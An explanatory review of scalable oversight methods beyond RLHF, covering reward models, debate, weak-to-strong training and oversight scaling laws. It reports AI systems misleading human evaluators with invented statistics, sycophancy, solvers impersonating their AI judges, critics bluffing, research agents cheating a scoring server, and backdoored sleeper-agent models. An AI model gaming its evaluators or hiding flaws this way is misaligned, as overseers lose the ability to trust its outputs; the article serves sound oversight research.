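# Scalable oversight beyond learning from human preferences

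## What is learning from human preferences, and where does it fall short?

Scalable oversight refers to methods that let people, or weaker AI systems, supervise AI systems whose work they cannot fully check. Developers usually teach a language model how to behave through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare the model's outputs, a second model learns to predict which output people prefer, and training pushes the first model toward outputs that the second scores highly. This works when people can tell good work from bad, but it falls short when the work is hard for them to check, such as a long program, a technical argument, or a day's unattended activity by an agent (a model that takes actions with tools).

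*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) introduced the term "scalable oversight" and explained it with a fictional robot that cleans offices. The owner wants an office that would still please them after a few hours of close inspection. Nobody can spend that long on every training example, so the developers rely on quicker checks, such as whether any dirt is visible on the floor. The original problem was therefore that a trustworthy judgement existed but took too long to obtain often. The term is now used more broadly. BlueDot Impact, which teaches a course on AI alignment, includes techniques that help people give accurate feedback on complex tasks, in training or after release, and acknowledges that the field has not agreed on what the term covers.

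### From comparisons to a trained model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the standard recipe in three steps. Developers first fine-tune a model on questions paired with good answers, so that it answers a question instead of merely continuing the text, as a raw model would. Next they collect comparisons, in which a person reads two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. Comparisons are useful because people can often recognize a good answer even when they could not write down what makes it good. From these choices the developers fit a reward model, which gives any answer a single score. Finally they use reinforcement learning to shift the language model toward answers that score well.

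The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, in which s is the score:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s(A) − s(B))))

Suppose the reward model gives answer A a score of 2.0 and answer B a score of 0.5. The formula turns the difference of 1.5 into 0.82, a prediction that 82 raters in 100 would pick A. Fitting then penalises the reward model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the rater's actual choice. If the rater picked A, the penalty is about 0.20 and the scores barely change. If the rater picked B, the penalty is about 1.70 and fitting moves the two scores closer together. Because the prediction depends only on the difference, adding 100 to both scores leaves it unchanged, so the scores don't show whether either answer is acceptable.

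In the last step, developers train the language model to score highly, but they subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, because training for the score alone can produce nonsense text that happens to score well. They measure the drift as KL divergence, a standard gauge of how far apart two probability distributions are. The ideal solution multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(β × score) and rescales so the total is one, where β is how hard the training pushes. If the model starts out giving answer A 20% of the time and answer B 80%, A rises to 53% with β at 1 and to 96% with β at 3.

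In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to OpenAI's GPT-3, using 40 contractors and rankings of answers to about 33,000 prompts. The contractors preferred answers from a trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original with 175 billion. On tasks such as summarising, where an answer should add nothing to the source text, the rate of made-up information was 21%, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Developers now combine RLHF with other training stages, including training on tasks whose answers a computer can check, but it remains the main way to instil qualities that nobody can reduce to a test.

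### The limits of the judge

Learning from human preferences depends on people correctly identifying the better answer. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how reliably people judge answers on two hard tasks. In one, 35 freelancers had three minutes to decide whether a model had picked the right one of two answers about a story. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens (word pieces), which take roughly 15 minutes to read. When judging outputs from a model before RLHF, the freelancers were wrong 41 to 43% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. In the other task, ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it. They misjudged 31% of the programs.

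The story questions were answerable, since groups of three to five readers with no time limit had already determined the right answers. Part of the shortfall therefore comes from raters having too little time, and a developer can pay for more of it, at least for a sample. Hiring raters with enough skill is harder once a model's work goes beyond what the available raters could have produced or followed themselves.

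### Rewarding what looks right

Because a reward model copies fallible judgements, its scores don't always match real quality. Reward hacking means scoring well on the training or test signal without doing what its designers meant it to measure. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a cleaning robot that is rewarded for seeing no mess and could earn the reward by shutting its eyes. BlueDot Impact cites a simulated robot hand that learned to hover in front of a ball, which the people judging it mistook for a grasp. According to Lambert, the reward model's score in RLHF typically keeps climbing while real quality rises and then declines. The drift penalty slows this divergence, but the score is still only a proxy for quality.

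A careful look would expose those failures, but Wen and colleagues tested whether training against a stand-in for human judgement would produce outputs that fool people. They trained two models of about 7 billion parameters each. For questions about stories, they tried two reward models, one fitted to people's judgements of arguments on this task and one fitted to general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare models. For programming, they had too few human judgements to fit a reward model. Their evaluators typically wrote two or three simple tests per program, so they instead rewarded any program that passed the two simplest of the benchmark's roughly 34 tests per problem. Evaluators then judged outputs from before and after training, on 250 questions per task, without knowing which was which.

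| Setting | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | Wrong outputs approved, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. With the task-specific reward, the evaluators did worse than chance after the model was trained. Lack of effort was not the cause, since they spent slightly longer evaluating the programs after the model's training than before. The trained model supported wrong answers with invented statistics and consistent arguments. Its programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. One program passed only 27% of the benchmark's tests but every test its evaluator wrote.

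These numbers are much weaker evidence about ordinary RLHF than they appear. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that training had cut the stories to roughly a tenth of their length. They checked the shortened stories with GPT-4o, which judged 86 to 88% of them too short to settle the answer. The reward models received the question, the two options and the argument, but not the story. Because the model being trained usually lacked the text it needed to find the right answer, and the reward model had no story to check it against, training could reward little besides a plausible argument. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories, switched to a newer base model and had it reason before answering, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. In the original set-up it had stayed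 near 50%.

Their rerun covers only one of the three settings and leaves out the human study. When they restored the truncation but kept the newer model and the reasoning, accuracy fell to about chance, yet the reward hacking did not return, so truncation can't be the whole explanation. Wen's team told them that it had withheld the information deliberately, to imitate raters who cannot check a long text, although the original paper had not mentioned this. The remaining result is conditional. If the reward cannot depend on the truth, training may improve persuasion instead, and human evaluators get worse at their job. Scalable oversight is concerned with that situation, but the experiment does not show how often it arises when raters can check the work.

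Later studies reached similar conclusions without that set-up. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu et al., 2025) used a simulated shop in which an assistant has a table of product features and the customer can see only the price. It compared small Llama models before and after RLHF aimed at the customer's immediate satisfaction. When the assistant had no information about a feature the customer wanted, it claimed the product had it 20.9% of the time before training and 84.5% after. When the table showed that the feature was missing, the false claim rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. The study also estimated what the model "believed" from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers. Those estimates had degraded much less than the claims had, because the model had mostly stopped reporting what it believed.

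*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) trained models with a reward based only on shifting a listener's belief. Against a stubborn listener, fabricated claims rose from about one per game to more than six within 100 training steps. No developer would choose that reward for an assistant, but the result shows how little training it takes to increase fabrication when the reward doesn't depend on truth.

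Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explained how a signal that people supply in good faith can do this in the case of sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with a user at the expense of accuracy. They proved that the change in how often any behaviour occurs is proportional to its covariance, in the starting model, with exp(β × score). Training therefore amplifies whatever the high-scoring answers already have in common. If answer A in the worked example agrees with a user's mistake and B corrects it, the same arithmetic raises the rate of agreement from 20% to 53% to 96%.

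Shapira and colleagues tested whether real reward models lean that way. For each of a set of prompts containing a user's error, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the error and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. Choosing the top-scoring answer from larger samples made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the others. So RLHF does not inherently favor flattery. Its effect on each prompt depends on raters' preferences, and on most of these prompts it favored correct answers.

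### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case outside the laboratory concerns ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Lambert recounts an exchange in which a user claimed to be a god and a prophet, and the model answered with admiration. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April and began withdrawing the update the next day.

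OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company believed that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. This was an early assessment of several changes made at once, so the case does not isolate the effect of the clicks.

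OpenAI's checks before release failed to catch the sycophancy. Its offline evaluations looked good, and in a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no release test that measured sycophancy, and it went ahead. The user trial was unlikely to reveal the problem because it measured much the same thing as the new training signal, which was whether people liked the responses. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, pointed out to Fortune (2025) that the company's own written specification for its models had a section against sycophancy. Neither the training nor the tests enforced it. Afterwards OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests and to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when the user metrics look good.

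### Approval in training, conduct elsewhere

Better raters would not solve every problem, because they can compare only some outputs on some prompts. BlueDot Impact argues that even perfectly accurate feedback leaves open what a model has learned to do in situations that training did not include, and that no developer can foresee all of these. Amodei and colleagues likewise worried that habits their robot learned in an office might be dangerous on a factory floor.

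There is evidence, however, that good conduct often carries over to situations that were rare in training. The models that Ouyang and colleagues trained followed instructions about computer code, and sometimes instructions in other languages, although both were very rare in the training data. Raters who had contributed nothing to training also preferred the new outputs at about the same rate as those who had. But raters' approval cannot rule out exceptions. Researchers have deliberately built "sleeper agents", models that write sound code unless a particular trigger appears in the prompt, in which case they write flawed code. A rater who never encountered the trigger would approve of such a model every time. Nobody has shown that ordinary RLHF produces such an extreme case, but sleeper agents prove that a model can have a perfect rating record and still have a serious hidden flaw. This is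 a greater concern for agents, because they meet a far wider range of circumstances than a question-answering model and act in them.

### What else a developer can do

One response is to replace or supplement people's comparisons with another training signal, such as written principles that an AI system applies, rewards that a computer can verify, or debates between models that a person judges. Any flaw in the new signal is also open to reward hacking. For example, Shapira and colleagues propose penalizing the model whenever a detector finds it agreeing with a mistake, but they warn that training may then exploit the detector's errors.

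Another approach is to leave the training alone and use a second system to examine the first. An oversight agent is an AI system trained or set up for this job. Some are investigator agents, which search for situations in which a model shows a specified behaviour. Others are monitors, which review what a working system does and raise alerts. Amodei and colleagues sketched the idea in 2016, as a reward function that is itself an agent and searches for cases that the system rates highly and a person would not. They added a condition that still applies, which is that the checker has to be, in some sense, more powerful than the system it checks.

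The remaining approach estimates how close a system is to failure, meaning how likely it is to fail or how small a change in conditions would make it fail. An investigator agent might return one alarming conversation, which proves that a behaviour is possible. With an estimate, developers can tell whether to expect that behaviour once in ten conversations or once in ten million, and whether the new version is worse than the old one. OpenAI's testers had no such estimate in April 2025. In practice, developers can combine the approaches by using an investigator's findings in an estimate, and they can train on either.

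### Scoring an overseer

Two standard rates describe the mistakes that human raters, monitors and measurements make. The detection rate is the share of bad cases that an overseer flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of good cases that it flags. Wen and colleagues call an approved wrong answer a "false positive", but it counts as a miss when the goal is to detect errors. With the task-specific reward, their evaluators' detection rate fell from 59% to 35%.

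A monitor's detection rate and false-alarm rate don't mean much without knowing how common bad runs are. Suppose a monitor detects 90% of bad runs and raises a false alarm on 1% of good ones. If 10 runs in 10,000 are bad, it will catch 9 of them and flag about 100 good ones, so only about one alert in twelve will come from a bad run.

Many overseers return a score, which counts as an alert if it exceeds a chosen threshold. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarizes performance across all thresholds. It is the probability that a random bad case scores higher than a random good one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. An overseer with a high AUROC on one kind of failure may do worse on another. An activation probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal numerical states, had reached an AUROC of 0.993 at detecting flawed programs from a sleeper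 agent. When Wen and colleagues tried a similar probe on the errors of their own RLHF-trained model, it did little better than chance.

A monitor is calibrated if its stated probabilities match real frequencies. For example, about one in ten of the runs it gives a 10% chance of being bad should turn out bad. AUROC does not measure calibration. A monitor that gave every bad run a 90% chance of being bad and every good run an 80% chance would have a perfect AUROC, but anyone who took its percentages at face value would shut down nearly every run.

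## What can replace human preferences as a training signal?

A substitute for a human rater has to judge difficult work more accurately than the rater does, and it has to stay accurate while a model is trained on it. The second requirement is harder because a signal that does well on a fixed set of answers may still contain errors that the model can learn to exploit. Most proposals use AI to supply the extra accuracy. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) explains that Google DeepMind favors this approach because supervision gets harder as a system becomes more capable relative to its overseer.

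### Written principles and AI judges

The most direct substitute for a human rater is another model. In Constitutional AI, which Bai and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in 2022, people write a short list of principles and a model applies them in two stages. In the first stage, the model answers a provocative prompt, criticises its answer under one of the principles and rewrites it. Developers then fine-tune the model on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, a model reads pairs of answers and picks the one in each pair that fits a principle better. Developers fit the reward model to these choices instead of human comparisons, then continue as in RLHF. This second stage is generally called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF).

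People judged the resulting model less harmful than one trained on human comparisons, and it evaded awkward questions less often. Bai and colleagues still used human comparisons to teach helpfulness, so AI feedback replaced only part of the human signal. An advantage of the principles is that anyone can read and change them, whereas tens of thousands of human comparisons leave the standard implicit.

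The main weakness is that the AI judge makes mistakes, and training rewards outputs that exploit them. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, measured this at Google DeepMind on competition-style mathematics problems whose answers they knew but kept out of training. A model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class wrote solutions. The smaller Flash Lite, which could solve about two thirds of the problems itself, judged each solution eight times, and the reward was the share of verdicts in the solution's favour. During training, the reward rose while the share of correct answers fell. Solutions began to include commentary that impersonated the judge, and about 90% did so by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's written verdicts meanwhile shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became superficial.

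The judge had a clear instruction to decide whether the final answer was correct, so better-written principles would probably not have helped. The reward hacking started sooner when Kenton and colleagues had the judge pick the better of two solutions, as RLHF does with people.

### Rewards that a program can check

Developers don't need a judge when a program can check the work. The program compares a final answer with a known one, runs tests on software, or runs a proof checker on a formal proof, and the model receives a reward of 1 if the work passes and 0 if it fails. In the same DeepMind experiment, accuracy on unseen problems peaked at 77.3% with rewards from an answer key, compared with 72.6% with rewards from the AI judge.

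But a program can reward only what it tests. The models described earlier, which learned to pass two simple tests with otherwise faulty programs, were earning this kind of reward. Checking only the final answer likewise rewards a correct number reached by bad reasoning. A proof checker is far stricter because it verifies every step of a formal proof, but someone still has to confirm that the formal statement expresses the intended theorem. Kenton and colleagues also found that the gap between the reward on training problems and on unseen ones was much larger with the answer key than with the AI judge, though they could not explain why. So a signal that is perfectly accurate on the training problems can still teach habits that carry over poorly to new ones.

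Many tasks have no answer key. For these, a developer can write a rubric, which is a list of criteria that an AI grader applies one by one. A rubric for a medical question might give 5 points for telling the user to call an ambulance and 3 for asking about current medication, and subtract 4 for recommending a dose without the information needed to choose one. An answer that does all three earns 4 points out of 8. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal et al., 2025) used rubrics written for individual medical and scientific questions, and found that training on them produced better models than training on a single overall score from an AI judge.

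Each rubric item is easier to judge than the whole answer, but the grader can still get it wrong, and a model gets no reward for good qualities the rubric leaves out. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) adds that designing rubrics often requires the human experts whose labour the AI grader was supposed to save, although developers can also derive rubrics from transcripts of a model's behaviour.

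### Scoring each step

Process supervision scores every step of a model's reasoning, so unlike a reward for the final answer, it shows the model where it went wrong. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI had people mark about 800,000 steps in a model's solutions to mathematics problems, and trained a reward model to predict the marks. They then used the reward model to choose among 1,860 solutions to each problem. Its choice was correct 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for a reward model trained only on final answers and 69.6% for taking the most common answer. They did not train the solver on the scores, so the experiment doesn't show how reliable the scores would remain during such training.

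DeepSeek tried process rewards, which score individual reasoning steps, for its R1 reasoning model in 2025 and gave them up. Outside well-structured mathematics, it is hard to say where one step ends and whether it was correct, and a learned scorer of steps is vulnerable to reward hacking like any other reward model. There is still a good argument for judging the steps. Kenton and colleagues point out that when their judge noticed a flaw in a solution, it still had to solve the problem itself, because the final answer might be right anyway. A judge of reasoning would only have had to confirm the flaw. This matters for scalable oversight because a person may be able to check one step of an argument that is too long to check as a whole, provided that somebody looks at the right step.

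### Debate

Debate trains models to point a judge to the step where an opposing argument fails. In the version Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two equally capable models argue for opposing answers, a judge picks the winner, and both train to win. The method assumes that a lie is harder to defend than to expose when the opponent is as capable as the liar. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large change to a piece of software. The critic claims that one function returns a wrong value for a certain input. The author traces the function and defends it, and the critic answers that one step calls a library that behaves differently in the installed version. The judge can then check the version number and ignore the rest of the code. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proved that, with ideal players, a judge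 of limited means can settle far harder questions by judging a debate than by working alone.

Early experiments gave debaters information that the judge lacked. Khan and colleagues (2024) let them read a story that the judge could not see. Debate raised accuracy from 60% unaided to 88% for human judges, and from 48% to 76% for model judges. Kenton and colleagues (2024) included mathematics, code and logic problems that the judge could read in full. On these problems, debate did not consistently beat the judge's own answer. Some of the early gain therefore seems to have come from debaters quoting the hidden text.

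Elasky and colleagues studied when debate helps a judge who can see everything. They paired stronger debaters with weaker judges on programming problems and on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles. In each debate, one model proposed a solution and a critic agreed or disagreed with it. They compared this with "consultancy", in which the proposer defends its answer and nobody replies. In three of the five pairings, debate improved the judge's verdicts by 7 to 16 points on a score that gives equal weight to right and wrong solutions. Almost all of the improvement came from the judge approving fewer wrong solutions. In the other two pairings, debate made no difference.

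Debate helped in the pairings where the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Both conditions were missing where debate failed, so five pairings can't show which matters more, but a developer can still measure both before relying on a debate. Later rounds of rebuttal added nothing, so one independent critique was enough.

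People may gain more from debate than models do. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran five experiments with 507 participants on little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements, with three turns each of at most 100 words. About half of the judges began with a false belief about the topic. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while talking to a single consultant made no real difference (51.3% to 48.8%). Debate corrected many people, but the average judge remained unreliable, since guessing would score 50%. Accuracy rose more, from 45.8% to 65.3%, when the judges' verdicts were combined in a weighted vote.

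Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although the fall could be due to chance. These judges started with much higher scores, so they had less room to improve. When several similar judges discussed their answers as a panel, a minority with the right answer gave way more often than a minority with the wrong one, even when the correct minority had been more confident. In diverse panels, a minority with the wrong answer gave way more often.

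None of these experiments trained the debaters, but a training signal has to stay reliable when models are trained on it. The 2026 study by Kenton and colleagues is the most informative on this point. They added a critic to their mathematics experiment, using the same model with a different prompt. If the judge's approval gave the solver a reward of r, the critic received 1 − r. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, a modest gain of about two points that closed 45% of the gap between the AI judge alone (72.6%) and the answer key (77.3%). More important, accuracy then held up as training continued, whereas it declined without the critic. This stability is valuable because a developer who has no answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

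The critic learned to hack the judge too. In early runs it wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won almost every exchange, because the judge favored longer ones. The researchers had to cap critiques at 150 words or fewer, and they regard judge hacking as the default outcome when the players are unrestrained. Some errors take more than 150 words to explain, so the cap keeps the critic from explaining them fully. One prompt told the critic to confirm correct solutions, but by late in training it rarely did, because it was rewarded only for disagreeing.

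When the judge was deliberately weakened, the critic began to bluff and invented quotations from the solution. Letting the solver reply brought accuracy close to its level with the standard judge. So although rebuttals added nothing in Elasky's tests of untrained debaters, they may help once the critic has trained against the judge. A concurrent study by Wells and colleagues found that accuracy rose in training while the critic increasingly won with spurious objections. Kenton's team notes that the starting model in that study had already largely mastered the easier problems, and suspects this is why the researchers weakened it artificially by limiting how long it could reason. Neither study tested questions without a definite answer, where developers would need debate most.

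### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Debate has a deeper problem that no word limit solves. A dishonest debater can break an easy question into pieces so that one piece is false and neither side can tell which. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a very large number that is the product of two primes. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime but doesn't reveal its factors, and no fast method of finding them is known. The dishonest debater claims that the number is prime, divides the range of possible smaller factors into ten intervals, and claims of each one that it contains no factor. The opponent knows that one of these ten claims is false, but would have to factor the number to say which. If the opponent challenges the wrong interval, it loses. If it picks the right one by luck, the dishonest debater divides that interval into ten more. Human debaters also came up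 with such arguments unprompted in experiments that Barnes described in 2020.

The authors' answer is prover-estimator debate, in which the critic no longer has to locate the flaw. The exchange works as follows:

1. The prover states an answer, and the estimator gives the probability that it is true.
2. The prover splits the claim into subclaims. The estimator gives joint probabilities for them, meaning a probability for every combination of true and false.
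3. The prover may say that the estimator's earlier figure was too high or too low. The protocol draws a set of true and false subclaims from the estimator's own probabilities, works out what they imply for the original claim, and rewards the prover if the estimator erred in the stated direction.
4. The prover picks one subclaim, and the process repeats until the subclaim is simple enough for a person to judge.

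In the example, the estimator can assign probabilities so that exactly one of the ten interval claims is false and each is equally likely to be the false one. Each claim then has a 90% probability of being true. A prover who doesn't know where the factor lies will usually pick a true claim, where the estimate is only 10 points off, and after another such split the error shrinks to about one point, so the prover has little to gain. Joint probabilities are essential here because an estimator that treated the ten claims as independent would assign a probability of 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, to all of them being true. That would contradict its earlier estimate that the number is certainly not prime, and the prover could profit from the inconsistency.

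The theorem shows that an honest estimator can limit a dishonest prover's winnings with computing effort comparable to the prover's, and that an honest prover can win if its argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρ × ε chance of being wrong. Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. A quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. For a proof of ten steps that must all hold, ρ is 10. The protocol has to reject some correct arguments that are too unstable, because it can't distinguish them from unstable arguments that are false.

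The protocol also has practical limits. The estimator's effort contains a factor of 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of subclaims in a split, so each additional subclaim multiplies that factor by eight. The guaranteed reward for an honest prover is 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ for a debate d levels deep. With ρ = 4 and three levels, that reward is 1/256, which is a weak training signal. A July 2026 revision corrected an error in the main theorem caused by the original definition of stability. The result describes what ideal training would achieve and is a much weaker guide to how language models would behave under the protocol.

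### Putting the pieces back together

Debate belongs to a family of proposals that turn one hard judgement into easier ones. In iterated amplification, which Christiano and colleagues proposed in 2018 and tried on small algorithmic puzzles, a person answers a hard question by splitting it up and passing the pieces to copies of the current model. A new model learns to produce the combined answer directly, and copies of that model help with harder questions. Recursive reward modelling, which Leike and colleagues proposed the same year, applies the idea to evaluation. An assistant trained with an ordinary reward model helps a person judge the next, more capable system, and those judgements are used to train the next reward model. In both methods, errors from one round enter the training data for the next.

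A serious objection to all these methods concerns how the answers to the parts are combined. Suppose ten studies each conclude that a new model is safe to release, and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion. If all ten rest on the same assumption about how models behave, and that assumption has a 10% chance of being false, the chance is one in ten. A judge can't tell which case applies by examining any single study, because the dependence is between studies. Correlated errors are likely when copies of one model did all the research. Splitting the question also doesn't remove the need for judgement. Experts will disagree about how much an experiment on a small model reveals about a large one, however narrow the question is.

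Prover-estimator debate partly addresses this problem. Its joint probabilities can express that several subclaims are likely to be true or false together, and its definition of stability allows any pattern of errors, so an argument can't count as stable by assuming that errors are independent. But the estimator gives joint probabilities only for the few subclaims within one split, so it would miss an assumption shared by distant branches of the argument. Its probabilities also only have to be good enough that the prover can't find fault with them, and if neither player suspects the shared assumption, neither will raise it.

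### Learning from a weaker supervisor

The methods so far try to improve the signal. Weak-to-strong generalisation starts from a flawed signal and relies on a capable model to learn the intended lesson anyway. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, set up an analogy at OpenAI in which a small model stands in for the human supervisor. They trained the small model on a task, had it label new examples, mistakes included, and trained a much larger model on those labels. For comparison they trained another copy of the large model on the true labels. The measure of success is the share of the performance gap recovered:

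gap recovered = (student − weak supervisor) / (ceiling − weak supervisor)

If the weak supervisor scores 60%, the student it trains 72%, and the student trained on true labels 80%, the share of the gap recovered is 12/20, or 0.6. A share of 0 means the student matched its supervisor, and 1 means it matched the student trained on true labels.

A large model can learn from a weaker model's labels because it often has the relevant knowledge already, and the labels only need to bring it out. On standard language tasks, GPT-4 trained by a supervisor at about the level of GPT-2 typically recovered around half of the gap between the supervisor's performance and that of GPT-4 trained on correct labels. It recovered nearly 80% when an extra training term rewarded it for keeping its own confident predictions over the labels. The figure was roughly 10% for predicting which ChatGPT answers people would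 prefer, which was the weakest result and the one closest to RLHF.

The chief danger is that the student learns to imitate the supervisor's mistakes. When the student was much more capable than the supervisor, Burns and colleagues saw its accuracy rise and then fall within a single pass through the data. They also give two reasons the method may work less well when humans supervise future models. Those models will probably be very good at predicting what a human would say, which would make human errors easier to imitate than a small model's. Today's models have also read a great deal of text by people who could do the tasks tested, so the knowledge may be unusually easy to draw out.

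Later work has confirmed some of these findings and addressed some of the problems. EleutherAI, a research group, tried several variants of the method, and only the confidence term showed possible signs of helping consistently. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives bounds on the student's error which imply that the supervisor must be accurate and well calibrated, and that the student should not train on the supervisor's labels for too long. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025), Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues found that when the new examples differ from those the supervisors learned on, the student often performs worse than its supervisors. Their remedy is to use several supervisors and learn during training how much weight to give each.

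The best results come from discarding doubtful labels. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) trained a probe on the weak model's activations to predict whether its answer was correct, and kept only the labels that the probe rated highest. In one test, the weak model answered 52.6% of multiple-choice questions correctly. A student model with 14 billion parameters scored 79.4% before training, 86.0% after training on randomly chosen weak labels, 87.1% on the filtered ones and 87.0% on true labels. Filtered labels matched or beat true labels in six of eight combinations of models. The probe needs some true labels for its own training, but they can come from easier questions. It carried over from one set of multiple-choice questions to another, but did worse when the task format changed, for example from multiple choice to chess. A developer would therefore need reliable labels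 for tasks much like the ones that people can't judge.

### AI systems working on the problem

In April 2026 Anthropic published *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues), an experiment in which AI agents did the research on weak-to-strong training. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked with a small supervisor, a student model about eight times its size, and a server that scored how much of the gap they recovered. The task was again to predict which of two chat answers people prefer. Two of the human researchers had reached 0.23 after seven days of tuning four published methods. The agents proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared their findings, and reached 0.97 after five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

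It is less clear how well the discoveries carry over to other settings. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the company's own summary, reports that the best method recovered 0.94 of the gap on mathematics and 0.47 on code. The second-best recovered 0.75 on mathematics but reduced performance on code. A trial on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's regular training system produced no significant improvement. The summary describes the method used in that trial as the agents' most effective, but the full write-up identifies it as one that had recovered 0.78 on the chat task, so the method that recovered 0.97 may not have been tested at full scale.

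The agents also cheated. The server accepted unlimited submissions, so some agents worked out the true answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. Others trained models from many random starting points and kept the one that happened to score best. On mathematics, one agent ignored the supervisor and had the student choose the most common answer, and on code, another ran the programs to see whether they worked. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified such entries. None of the researchers had predicted these hacks, and new ones appeared after they patched the set-up. The agents improving the student model therefore needed supervision too, even though their score was objective.

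In an Anthropic follow-up that came closer to the real problem, Claude Sonnet 5 had 60 hours to repair an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet gone through most of its alignment training. Sonnet's best method used just over 2,000 training examples and closed 65% of the distance to a perfect score on safety benchmarks, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. This is strong evidence that a weaker model can do useful work on a stronger one. But Anthropic judged success by the benchmarks, so failures they don't cover went unmeasured, and it did not test whether the improvement would survive extensive further reinforcement learning. In the wider project, a monitor found attempts to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 transcripts.

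### How oversight fares as the gap widens

If a trusted model can supervise one slightly stronger than itself, that one might supervise the next, and so on up a ladder. Burns and colleagues found that such intermediate steps helped on chess puzzles, helped only slightly on language tasks and did nothing for predicting preferences. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to estimate how often a whole ladder would hold. They used Elo ratings, which come from chess. If the overseer's rating is G and its adversary's is H, the overseer wins with probability

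P(overseer wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

so a player rated 400 points below an opponent wins about 9% of the time. Engels and colleagues had many language models play four games against one another, gave each model separate ratings as overseer and as adversary, and fitted lines showing how these rise with general ability, for which they used Chatbot Arena ratings. They then calculated the best number of steps for bridging a gap of 400 points in general ability.

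| Game | The overseer's task | Who gains more from general ability | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers identify the one secret killer among them | Overseer | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge picks the true side | Overseer | 51.7% |
| Backdoor code | An auditor spots a hidden malfunction in a program | Adversary | 10.0% |
| Wargames | A monitor stops a fictional AI from escaping, in a role-play | Overseer | 9.4% |

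Debate is barely an exception, because its 51.7% success rate is scarcely better than no oversight: a judge who guesses wins half of all debates. The success rates generally fall further as the gap grows. In debate, the judge's rating rose with general ability while the debaters' stayed flat, which is encouraging for debates between models like today's. The trend runs the other way in backdoor code, but this is less alarming than it first appears, because stronger models were better at writing a working backdoor but no better at hiding it.

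These percentages are extrapolated from fitted lines, not observed in play. For example, even the strongest backdoor writers barely exceeded a 50% success rate against the weakest auditors. The adversaries were also prompted to deceive rather than trained to, and a model that role-plays an escape in a story may have little in common with one that tries to escape. The ladder calculation assumes that the steps are independent and multiplies their chances of success, so three steps at 80% give 51%. On a real ladder, each newly trusted model supervises the next, and Engels and colleagues acknowledge that errors could compound across steps.

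## How are specialised oversight agents built and trained?

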